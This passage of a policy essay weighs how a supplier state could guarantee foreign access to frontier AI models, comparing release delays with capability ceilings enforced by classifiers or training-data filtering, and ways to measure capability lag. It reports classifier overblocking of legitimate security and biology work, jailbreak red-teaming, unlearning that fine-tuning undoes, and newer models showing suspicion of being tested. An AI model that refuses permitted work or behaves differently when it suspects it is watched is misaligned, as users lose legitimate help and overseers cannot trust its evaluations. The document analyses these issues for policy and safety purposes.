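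It would still want the power to withdraw a model if someone discovered a serious danger after release. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it uses a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. An access guarantee could include such a power, with a time limit and a duty to give reasons. The June executive order offers nothing comparable because, under its closing provisions, it creates no right enforceable against the United States.

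## The case for withholding dangerous capabilities instead of time

A delay is a poor way to control a dangerous skill because it also holds back the model's harmless uses. A model that can write attack software can also mark essays and check customs forms. Under a six-month delay, a recipient's teachers and customs officers have to wait for the model, and criminals can still use it for attacks once the six months are over. Under a capability ceiling, the recipient would get the current model at once, but it would not help anyone break into computers or make a virus deadlier.

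Whether delaying a model or withholding its dangerous capabilities works better depends largely on whether the danger passes. Delay removes much of the danger from a model that finds software flaws, because developers can patch the flaws in the meantime, but nobody can make people immune to a new virus in a few months. If a model could help make such a virus, waiting six months to release it would barely reduce the danger, so a supplier that relied on delay alone could never release it.

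William MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought already includes a rudimentary ceiling on dangerous capabilities. It defines a "safe" model partly as one that cannot help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans, such as developing novel bioweapons, and a "secure" model partly as one that nobody could realistically alter into an unsafe one. These definitions cover every model the project builds, so the same ceiling would apply to its members and to outsiders. MacAskill does not explain how to build such a model.

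### Blocking requests to a full model

One method leaves the dangerous skill in the model and controls who can use it. A developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and adds classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers they flag as dangerous.

In June 2026, Anthropic used classifiers to turn one model into two products: Fable 5, for the general public, and Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. When Fable's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Mythos 5 runs without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95 percent of Fable sessions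 involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos.

In the blocked fields, this ceiling works like a delay. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May, so the model was about a month old when it began answering Fable's blocked cyber requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, still sends these requests to Opus 4.8, by then about six months old. Blocked biology requests go to the newer Opus 5.

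OpenAI followed a similar plan with GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it would offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through its Daybreak programme.

Anthropic's test results allow a rough comparison between what users lose under a ceiling and what they lose under a delay. *Made with Fable 5.1* and *Claude Mythos 5.2* give scores for the limited and less limited versions of the same model, and for the previous public model. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests programming, and Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 tests scientific research.

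| Test | Newest model with fewer limits | Newest model under the public ceiling | Previous public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Mythos 5.1: 60.9% | Fable 5.1: 55.8% | Fable 5: 42.0% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Mythos 5.2: 75.3% | Fable 5.2: 74.6% | Fable 5.1: 52.6% |

On both tests, using the previous model lowered the score far more than accepting the ceiling did. The 0.7-point gap in the second row is smaller than the test's margin of error. These are the developer's own figures, though, and most of the tasks probably lie outside the blocked fields. According to Financial Express' *What is Claude Fable 5?*, the outside evaluator Vals AI found that Fable 5 performed 5 percent better overall than Opus 4.8, which cost about half as much. By that measure, a recipient limited to the older model would have lost little at the time.

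### What the public ceiling cost its users

People who work in a blocked field bear nearly all the burden of a ceiling. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post, according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, another security researcher, found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Defenders need to write secure code, so on these accounts the ceiling hindered some of the people it was supposed to protect.

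Biologists had it worse, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the overblocking as a running joke, but also reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

Anthropic knew that the limits were too broad. It explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Instead, it released the model with cruder limits and refined them while people used it. In August it rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. Most questions about symptoms and laboratory results then got through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the older model.

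Fable 5.1 followed in September and was allowed to find software flaws but not to write exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Anthropic expected about 60 percent fewer cyber interruptions per session in its programming tool. According to the model's system card, however, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, and some harmless requests would still fail. Early testing of Fable 5.2 in November showed a further drop in blocks of about 55 percent.

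All these counts come from Anthropic. Fewer blocks are an improvement only if the safeguards still stop dangerous requests, and the company says the newest safeguards are as robust as the previous ones.

A recipient should also be wary of an average rate, because it can hide large differences between users. If a classifier is triggered in 5 percent of sessions overall, a travel agency might never trigger it, while a penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, might trigger it repeatedly. A guarantee could instead set a maximum rate of wrongful blocks for each profession that matters to the recipient, measured on an agreed sample of harmless requests.

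Classifiers have another drawback for governments, because the supplier has to inspect what their officials ask. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic required customers to let it keep all traffic for 30 days, which helped it detect attacks that spread across many requests. A foreign ministry might reasonably object to leaving a month of its work with an American company. Anthropic has since announced a system that keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls, with automated monitoring still in place.

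A developer also cannot promise that classifiers will always work. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible and tries to make any remaining jailbreak slow and costly enough to catch. The supplier's government may be less tolerant of jailbreaks, as the June suspension of both models showed.

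### Models that never learned the material

Classifiers protect a model only while it stays on machines the supplier controls. If the recipient will hold the weights, the developer needs a way to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the full data, but for others they first removed documents about biology that might be relevant to weapons.

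Their filter had two stages. A simple search flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list that an AI model had compiled from sensitive biology papers. More than 90 percent of documents passed this search. A small classifier then read the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training text. The two-stage filter added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

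The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology. These questions are a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it. Filtering caused no apparent loss on subjects other than biology.

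The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted this retraining for more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after training.

Those other safeguards included a form of unlearning, which tries to suppress something a finished model already knows. The team tested a version called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. It matched filtering on ordinary tests but quickly wore off when the researchers trained the model further, even on unrelated encyclopaedia articles. A recipient of guaranteed access would often want to retrain a model on its own laws or medical records, and a capability limit that wears off during such honest use would be little help to either side.

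Filtering has limits too. The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it in a request. Adding circuit breaking made this harder, but no combination of defenses withstood every attack the team tried. The models were also far smaller than frontier models, and a test of facts does not measure whether a model could help with real weapons work.

O'Brien and colleagues see a use for the first of these limits when the supplier hosts the model, because the supplier could let only trusted users connect the filtered model to a database of the missing knowledge. A recipient's vaccine laboratory could then get full help from the same model that its schools use.

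Anthropic has tried a related approach on a much larger model, Claude Opus 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the company kept cybersecurity tasks out of the model's training. It still added safeguards that send flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, so it evidently did not think leaving out those tasks was enough.

If filtering worked on frontier models, a supplier could hand over a model's weights with less fear of helping someone build a weapon. The recipient could still break the agreement and keep the model's other capabilities.

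### When general skill includes the dangerous skill

Leaving material out of training removes a skill only if the skill comes from that material. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies. Its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models by reasoning about the biology, though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

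Hacking is probably harder still to separate from general skill, since much of it is programming. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations expects general-purpose models to get better at security work as their reasoning improves. Anthropic's results are consistent with that. Its general model Opus 5.5, with safeguards switched off, rediscovered 81.3 percent of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 78.3 percent for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave only to vetted organisations.

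A developer could remove more of the training data, but the model would then lose useful skills as well. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that an agreement might limit programming code to 5 percent of a model's training data, to prevent the model from automating AI research. He was designing a ban on frontier development, where weaker models are the goal. A recipient promised a current model would probably not accept one trained on so little code.

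Confirming that a ceiling has worked is also difficult. Scher notes that evaluators cannot currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because a model that fails their tests may still have the skill. He also finds serious robustness problems with data filtering, unlearning, refusal training and evaluation, though he thinks each may still help. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, than in those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic concedes that this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

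Filtering therefore looks more promising for weapons biology than for hacking, because some of the danger in biology comes from specialised facts. Even in biology, the virus-shell result is a reason to keep using classifiers with a filtered model.

### Who decides what is dangerous

Anthropic changed Fable's limits in August, September and November. A recipient guaranteed only "the current model with appropriate safeguards" would have had to accept each change. Anthropic mostly loosened the limits, but the same guarantee would have allowed it to tighten them.

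A safety limit can also protect a commercial lead. In August, Anthropic admitted that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Its own protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Anthropic gives sound safety reasons for the limit and says it aims to give professional biologists access. But a country with a large pharmaceutical industry would still fall behind while the limit lasted, and it could not easily tell whether the limit was meant to keep people safe or to protect the company's lead.

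Nationality affects access to Mythos, the less limited version. Fable has the same limits for any paying customer, whether in Munich or Boston, but when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of American organisations could use it. The company said it was working with the US government to admit foreign partners. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial cyber or biomedical work could apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, though Anthropic still decides which applicants to accept.

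A recipient could ask for the same public ceiling as the supplier's country, and for its hospitals and security teams to qualify for the fuller version on the same terms as those in the supplier's country. This would protect the recipient better than a long list of permitted uses, because the supplier's own customers would also suffer from any excessive limit and complain about it. Such complaints seem to have helped loosen Fable's ceiling within two months.

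Some defensive work may not need direct access to the less limited model. Anthropic lets business customers outside its cyber programme use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and tracks the repairs. A supplier could offer a recipient's banks that product before it was ready to let them prompt the model freely.

### A ceiling that rises with the market

A capability ceiling loses most of its purpose once anyone can download an open-weight model that exceeds it. Criminals would use the free model, and the ceiling would restrict only the people who respected it. Anthropic's own account of the risk focuses on help that a malicious actor could not get elsewhere.

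The Kyl-Bingaman amendment, which Congress passed in 1996, bars US agencies from licensing companies to collect or distribute satellite images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from commercial sources. The limit therefore loosens as others sell more detailed images. For many years, regulators set it at two metres per pixel, so a car was about two pixels long.

The rule was supposed to follow the market, but regulators were slow to update it. By 2012, the French Pléiades satellites were supplying commercial images at about half a metre, finer than the American limit allowed. Archaeologists at Oxford, who use such images to monitor threatened sites, later pointed out that the limit was out of date. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which licenses private American imaging satellites, did not change it until 2020, after finding that foreign companies readily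 sold images of Israel at 0.4 metres. American companies could then use 25 pixels to show an area they had previously had to show in one.

An AI agreement could avoid much of that delay by setting review dates in advance. Every three months, for example, an agreed laboratory could test the best open-weight model in each blocked field and raise the ceiling to match. If the supplier missed a review, the recipient could present its own test results, and the ceiling would rise unless the supplier disproved them.

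Testing would still be harder than it was for satellites. A satellite company advertises the resolution of its images, and a buyer can check the claim by looking at one. A model's measured skill at hacking depends on the tasks, the tools and how long the model may work. Anthropic compares cyber scores on one benchmark but warns that each developer's scores come from different tasks, so even the companies lack a common measure.

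The supplier could also fairly object to raising the ceiling automatically for weapons biology. A single reckless release by an open-weight developer would oblige the supplier to loosen its own limits, and the supplier's stronger model might still help an attacker in ways the free one could not. Raising the ceiling quickly does more good for hacking, where defenders need the same tools as attackers. Open-weight developers could make the problem less urgent by filtering their training data, which would keep the free alternatives below the ceiling for longer.

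### Combining a short delay with a longer ceiling

A ceiling covers only the dangers that someone has already identified. Testers may find others shortly before or after a model's release, such as an unexpected skill at designing parts of viruses. A short delay for every use gives them time to look, and after the delay ends, a ceiling blocks general use of the dangerous capabilities they found.

In 2026, American developers improvised both a general delay and limits on dangerous uses. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 briefly delayed every use, while Anthropic sold Fable widely right away but reserved certain cyber and biology uses for Mythos customers. A treaty could combine the two measures and set a separate end date for each.

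Suppose a developer starts selling a model on 1 January, under a guarantee with a two-month delay. The recipient's ministries and companies get the model on 1 March, without its exploit-writing or advanced virology capabilities. Its vetted cyber defenders get the less limited version before March, on the same day as the supplier's own trusted organisations. In September, a free model matches the supplied one at writing exploits, so the cyber limit ends. The virology limit stays until a joint review, although approved laboratories can use the full model in the meantime.

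A clause could let the recipient skip the two-month wait by accepting a cruder ceiling, as Fable's first customers did. A government that mainly wants translation and office work would lose little by taking the model early with all of biology blocked, while one with a large medical research sector might prefer to wait.

Negotiators would still have to decide what happens when testers discover a new danger on the last day of the delay. The supplier would need the power to add a field to the ceiling immediately, and the recipient would need protection against a supplier that kept adding fields. Each addition could apply to the supplier's own public from the first day and expire after 90 days unless the supplier showed its evidence to a joint panel.

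## Measuring lag by calendar, benchmark or effective compute

A state that asks for a model "close to the frontier" could mean close in time, in test scores or in the computing effort that went into the model. These measures can give very different results. In April 2026, one Chinese model was two months behind the American frontier on some tests and eight months on others.

Let *F*(*t*) be the score of the best model on date *t*, on some agreed test, and *R*(*t*) the score of the best model the recipient has on that date. Then:

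- Score gap = *F*(*t*) − *R*(*t*)
- Look-back lag = *t* − *s*, where *s* is the first date on which *F* reached *R*(*t*)
- Calendar clause: *R*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − *L*), so the recipient always has the best model of *L* months ago

*F* can describe any of the three frontiers, although a recipient cannot see scores for the internal one.

Suppose the models A, B and C from the invented clause score 50, 60 and 70. On 1 October, a recipient with a six-month delay still has A, which came out on 1 January. The recipient's score gap is 20 points and its look-back lag is nine months.

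The frontier rises in a step each time a new model takes the lead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score per model, has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. If the frontier instead rose smoothly by *r* points a month, a delay of *L* months would always mean a gap of *r* × *L* points. Most of the conversions below assume a smooth rise, which is a fair approximation over a year but a poor one over a month.

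### What a fixed delay costs when progress speeds up

Task length is one way to measure how much capability users lose to a delay. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. If horizons double every *T* months, the newest model's horizon is 2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup> times that of the best model from *L* months earlier.

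Estimates of *T* differ a lot. METR's data for 2019 to 2025 give about seven months, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days since 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) converts benchmark scores into time horizons and gets four to five months.

| Doubling time | Newest model's horizon, compared with a model six months older | Older model's horizon if the newest can do 8-hour tasks |
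|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times as long | 4.4 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 times as long | 2.8 hours |
| 89 days | 4.1 times as long | 1.9 hours |

A recipient that accepted a six-month delay based on the seven-month trend would expect its model to handle tasks a little over half as long as the frontier model's. If progress followed the 89-day trend instead, its model would handle tasks a quarter as long, even though nobody had broken the agreement.

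The bottom row may be too pessimistic. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces the ECI, finds that METR's horizons began growing 40 percent faster in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time only to five months. It finds a larger change in its own index, where the best score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024.

Negotiators could adjust the delay as the trend changes. To stop the newest model's horizon from exceeding *k* times that of the recipient's model, they would set the delay at *T* × log<sub>2</sub> *k*, where *T* is the doubling time. If *k* is two, the delay equals the doubling time, so it would be seven, four or three months. But the supplier would have the least time for patching and testing when models were improving fastest, and both sides would have a reason to dispute METR's estimates.

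A plain calendar clause is attractive mainly because nobody has to test anything. Its weaknesses are that the supplier controls the release dates and that one model name can cover several versions. OpenAI sold two versions of GPT-4 in 2023, and Epoch AI scores the March version at 126 and the June version at 122. The margins of error overlap, so the June version may not have been worse, but a recipient promised "GPT-4" could not have insisted on the March version.

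The clause should also specify the level of reasoning effort. Developers sell the same model at several levels, which determine how long it works on a problem before answering. Epoch AI lists the same score for GPT-5.5 at every level, from no reasoning to the maximum. A supplier that sold the recipient only the lowest level could still cite that score.

### How item response theory turns many tests into one score

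A clause based on scores needs a test that still works after models improve. Epoch AI observes that benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models, tend to saturate within one to three years, so a ten-year agreement would outlast several of them. Once a benchmark saturates, the best models score too close to full marks for it to separate them.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, avoids this problem by combining tests. Suppose some pupils sit an arithmetic exam, some an algebra exam, and some both. If those who sit both do much worse in algebra, the algebra exam is probably harder, and the estimated ability of a pupil who took only algebra should be adjusted upward. With enough overlap, a single calculation can estimate every pupil's ability and every exam's difficulty.

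Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the idea to AI models with this formula:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

*C* is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

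The formula also explains saturation. Those ten points of capability add 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI, but ten more, from 160 to 170, would raise the expected score only from about 96 to 99 percent. A few faulty questions could hide a difference that small, even though the ten points represent more than eight months of progress at the recent rate.

Ho and colleagues fitted an early version of the model to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores, without using dates or computing power. The resulting scale has no natural unit, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a five-point gain corresponded to about a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. On that basis, an eight-point gap means tasks about three times as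 long.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues accept that this is false but defend it as a simplification that works fairly well. They found, for example, that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A recipient that mainly wanted help with reading medical scans could therefore receive a model that has the promised ECI but reads scans worse than expected. Such a recipient would do better to add a separate test for that use.

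### Why eight points can mean four months or six and a half

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight ECI points, according to Epoch. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with about 15 in an earlier estimate. At those rates, the gap equals 6.4 to 6.9 months of progress, but Epoch's own look-back estimate for the same gap is four months.

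Much of the difference comes from how Epoch treats uncertainty. Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score each time. If an open-weight model beats an older frontier model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, Epoch counts it as having caught up, even if it is probably worse. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag rose to six months.

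The frontier advances in steps, so the measured lag also depends on which models count as level. On 1 May 2026, the best open-weight model in Epoch's table was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which scored 151.6, almost eight points below GPT-5.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to pass 151.6, on 18 November 2025, which gives a look-back lag of 5.4 months. But Gemini 3 Pro scored less than two points higher than Kimi. If Kimi counts as level with it, the lag starts on 11 December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, and falls to 4.6 months. If Kimi counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro too, the lag falls to 2.8 months.

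Epoch's tolerance is reasonable for research, where the aim is to avoid declaring a difference that may not exist. In an access guarantee it would favour the supplier, because less certain scores make it harder to show that the supplied model is worse. A supplier could therefore shorten its measured lag by allowing fewer tests. A recipient should ask for the stricter comparison of central estimates.

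### A six-month clause in September 2026

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its ECI that month was 167. On 10 September, a recipient with a six-month delay would have had the best model available on 10 March. That was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released on 5 March and which scored about 158.5. The recipient would have been about 8.5 points behind, with a look-back lag of just over six months. At 14 points a year, a six-month delay should produce a gap of seven points, so the recipient would have been about 1.5 points further behind than the trend implied.

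Two months later, the same clause would have left the recipient with a considerably larger score gap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November, above the trend. By then the recipient would have had GPT-5.5 Pro, the best model of 9 May, at about 162. The recipient's look-back lag would still have been under seven months, but its score gap would have grown to about 12 points.

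If the agreement had instead capped the score gap at eight points, then on the day Fable 5.2 came out the supplier would have owed the recipient a model scoring at least 166. Astra, then only two months old, would have qualified. A cap on the score gap protects the recipient best after a sudden jump in capability. A supplier worried about new dangers would also want the most time then, so it would probably accept such a cap only with a minimum delay for testing or a capability ceiling.

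These calculations depend on when Epoch makes them. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in the table Epoch used for its January-to-May comparison and 161.7 in a later one, although the model had not changed. At the trend rate, that difference equals two months of progress. Epoch calculates all the scores together, so new results for one model can change the others. It also changed its statistical method in November, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. By then it listed Astra at 169.

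The two sides would have to agree which edition of the index counted and keep a copy of its data. Epoch's new method, which Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, might make disputes easier to settle because it allows direct comparisons between models. Epoch now gives Astra a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. An arbitrator could apply probabilities like these more easily than two scores with overlapping margins of error.

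### Saturated and contaminated tests

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's testing center, estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American models and roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI used a simpler form of item response theory, in which questions differ in difficulty but share the same slope. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, however, the model looked level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

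Other estimates lie between these figures. DeepSeek said its model was three to six months behind, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb calculated a look-back lag of 2.2 months from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score.

CAISI is part of the American government, so a recipient might suspect it of choosing tests that favor American models. But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and Epoch's scores support its finding. GPT-5 was the first model to reach V4 Pro's ECI of 149, and it came out 8.5 months before V4 Pro.

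The estimates differ partly because some benchmarks are saturated. On three mathematics contests in CAISI's set, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100, so the contests barely separated them. On PortBench, where models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

PortBench is also unpublished, which makes contamination less likely. If a benchmark's questions are on the internet, a developer may train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model can score well without having the skill being tested. A developer can also concentrate on the skills that popular benchmarks reward. Epoch says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers aim more aggressively at public ones.

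An agreement would therefore need unpublished tests, but a recipient has little reason to trust a test that only the supplier has seen. A joint laboratory could write the questions and replace them regularly. Outside checks would also help. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch has begun auditing benchmarks.

Developers normally want their newest model to score as high as possible, but a score clause would also give the supplier a reason to want a low score, because a smaller score gap would reduce what it owed the recipient. The supplier could avoid a rating without cheating by declining to have the model tested, since Epoch requires at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 percent before it rates a model.

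Even safeguards added in good faith can lower a model's benchmark score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long assignments, and passed them to the older Opus 4.8. If the clause measured the frontier by the public Fable while the supplier's own companies used Mythos, the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

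The index may also change. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5 at 64.9 when it launched on 9 June. yaroslavvb's 17 June copy of the index, which used version 4.1, listed it at 60. Developers can also keep private versions. An online reference page titled *Epoch AI* reports that Anthropic has adapted the ECI for internal use with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. A promise to stay within eight points on such an index would mean little to a recipient.

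### The software around the model

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, stores its notes and controls what it sees at each step. On the day GPT-6 Astra began to roll out, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for it on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory.

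A recipient with Astra and only the standard harness would have had no lag by any measure of the model itself, but its engineers would have had a much weaker system than OpenAI's engineers had. An access guarantee should therefore cover the tools and settings that the supplier's own customers get, as well as the model.

CAISI uses the same kind of harness and the same computing limits for every model it compares. This makes the comparison fairer, but it can understate how well a model performs with software its developer has tailored to it. CAISI notes that its scores on one programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, harness and computing limits. Negotiators would need results from a common harness to compare the models, and results from each developer's best harness to compare what users can do with them.

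A score can also leave out differences in speed. OpenAI reports that in its simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. A recipient with Sol would be about seven percentage points behind on the test, and its model would take nearly twice as long per task.

### Effective compute

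Lag can also be measured without tests, by comparing models' effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. Suppose that the computation used to train leading models grows fivefold a year and that algorithms become three to six times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows 15- to 30-fold a year. If a "generation" means a tenfold increase, it lasts about ten months at the slower rate (12 / log<sub>10</sub>(15)) and eight months at the faster one (12 / log<sub>10</sub>(30)). A six-month delay would leave the recipient's model with about 18% to 26% of the frontier's effective compute.

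A generation would last longer if growth in computing slowed. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The largest training runs may grow at a different rate, but if they also grew only 2.5-fold a year, a generation would last between 10 and 14 months. A clause that kept a recipient "one generation behind" would then make it wait longer, even if the supplier had done nothing to cause the delay.

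Training compute is also a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than the earlier GPT-4.5, but GPT-5's ECI is 12 points higher. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train Grok 3, about five times its more speculative estimate for GPT-5, but Grok 3 scores 11 points lower than GPT-5. A supplier that had promised a model with a certain amount of training compute could have kept that promise with the weaker model.

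In principle, the algorithmic part of effective compute corrects for this, since GPT-5's developers evidently got more from each operation. But researchers can't directly observe a model's algorithmic efficiency from outside. They infer it from how well models perform on benchmarks for the computation used, so the estimates have the same problems as the benchmarks. The estimates also vary: Ho and colleagues describe theirs as higher than those in earlier work, though broadly consistent with it.

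For the newest closed models, outsiders often lack even the first half of the calculation, training compute. Epoch's table includes estimates for several Chinese open-weight models of 2026, such as 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but leaves the figure blank for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and most other closed models of that year. A recipient would have to rely on the supplier's figures, and the two sides would still have to decide whether to count the compute used for failed runs, generating training data and answering queries.

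### Compute thresholds in law

The United States came close to enforcing a compute threshold for exporting model weights. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, so the controls would have loosened as open-weight models improved. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

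Two models released within weeks of the rule's publication showed how poorly its threshold tracked capability. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model on 20 January, and xAI announced Grok 3 in February. Epoch gives both an ECI of about 139, although it estimates that Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much computation to train. Grok 3 was above the threshold, so xAI would have needed a licence to export its weights to many buyers who could already download an equally capable model. If officials had judged "less powerful" by test scores, Grok 3 might have avoided the controls, but they would have needed an agreed test.

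A compute threshold is still useful because a developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it, whereas benchmarks require an existing model. It is therefore better suited to limiting what a recipient may build than to defining what a supplier must provide.

Even as a limit on development, a fixed compute threshold permits more capable models as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three to six times as efficient each year, then two years after signing, a training run at MacAskill's limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would match one that required between 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> and 3.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP at signing. A recipient could keep its promise and still be able to train a better model of its own each year, so the supplier would have to keep improving the model it provided for the agreement to remain worth keeping.

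## How far apart the internal, public and open-weight frontiers are

In 2026, estimates of how far the best open-weight models trailed the best public ones ranged from about two to ten months. If a recipient can already download a model four months behind the public frontier, guaranteed access to a model six months behind adds very little.

Most of the measurements come from three organisations. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists Epoch's own findings by date. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares models' hacking skills. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and then another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2. It published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July 2026.

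| Comparison | Period | Measured by | Measure and method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open against closed | January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | Average on the ECI | 3 months, 7 points |
| Open against closed | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Daily average on the ECI, near-ties counted as level | 4 months, 8 points |
| Open against closed | About 2025 | UK AISI | Other organisations' data | 4 to 8 months |
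| Open against closed, cyber | Open models of January to September 2025 | UK AISI | Internal hacking tests | 6 to 10 months |
| Open against closed, cyber | Open models of April to June 2026 | UK AISI | 70 short tasks, plus attacks on simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
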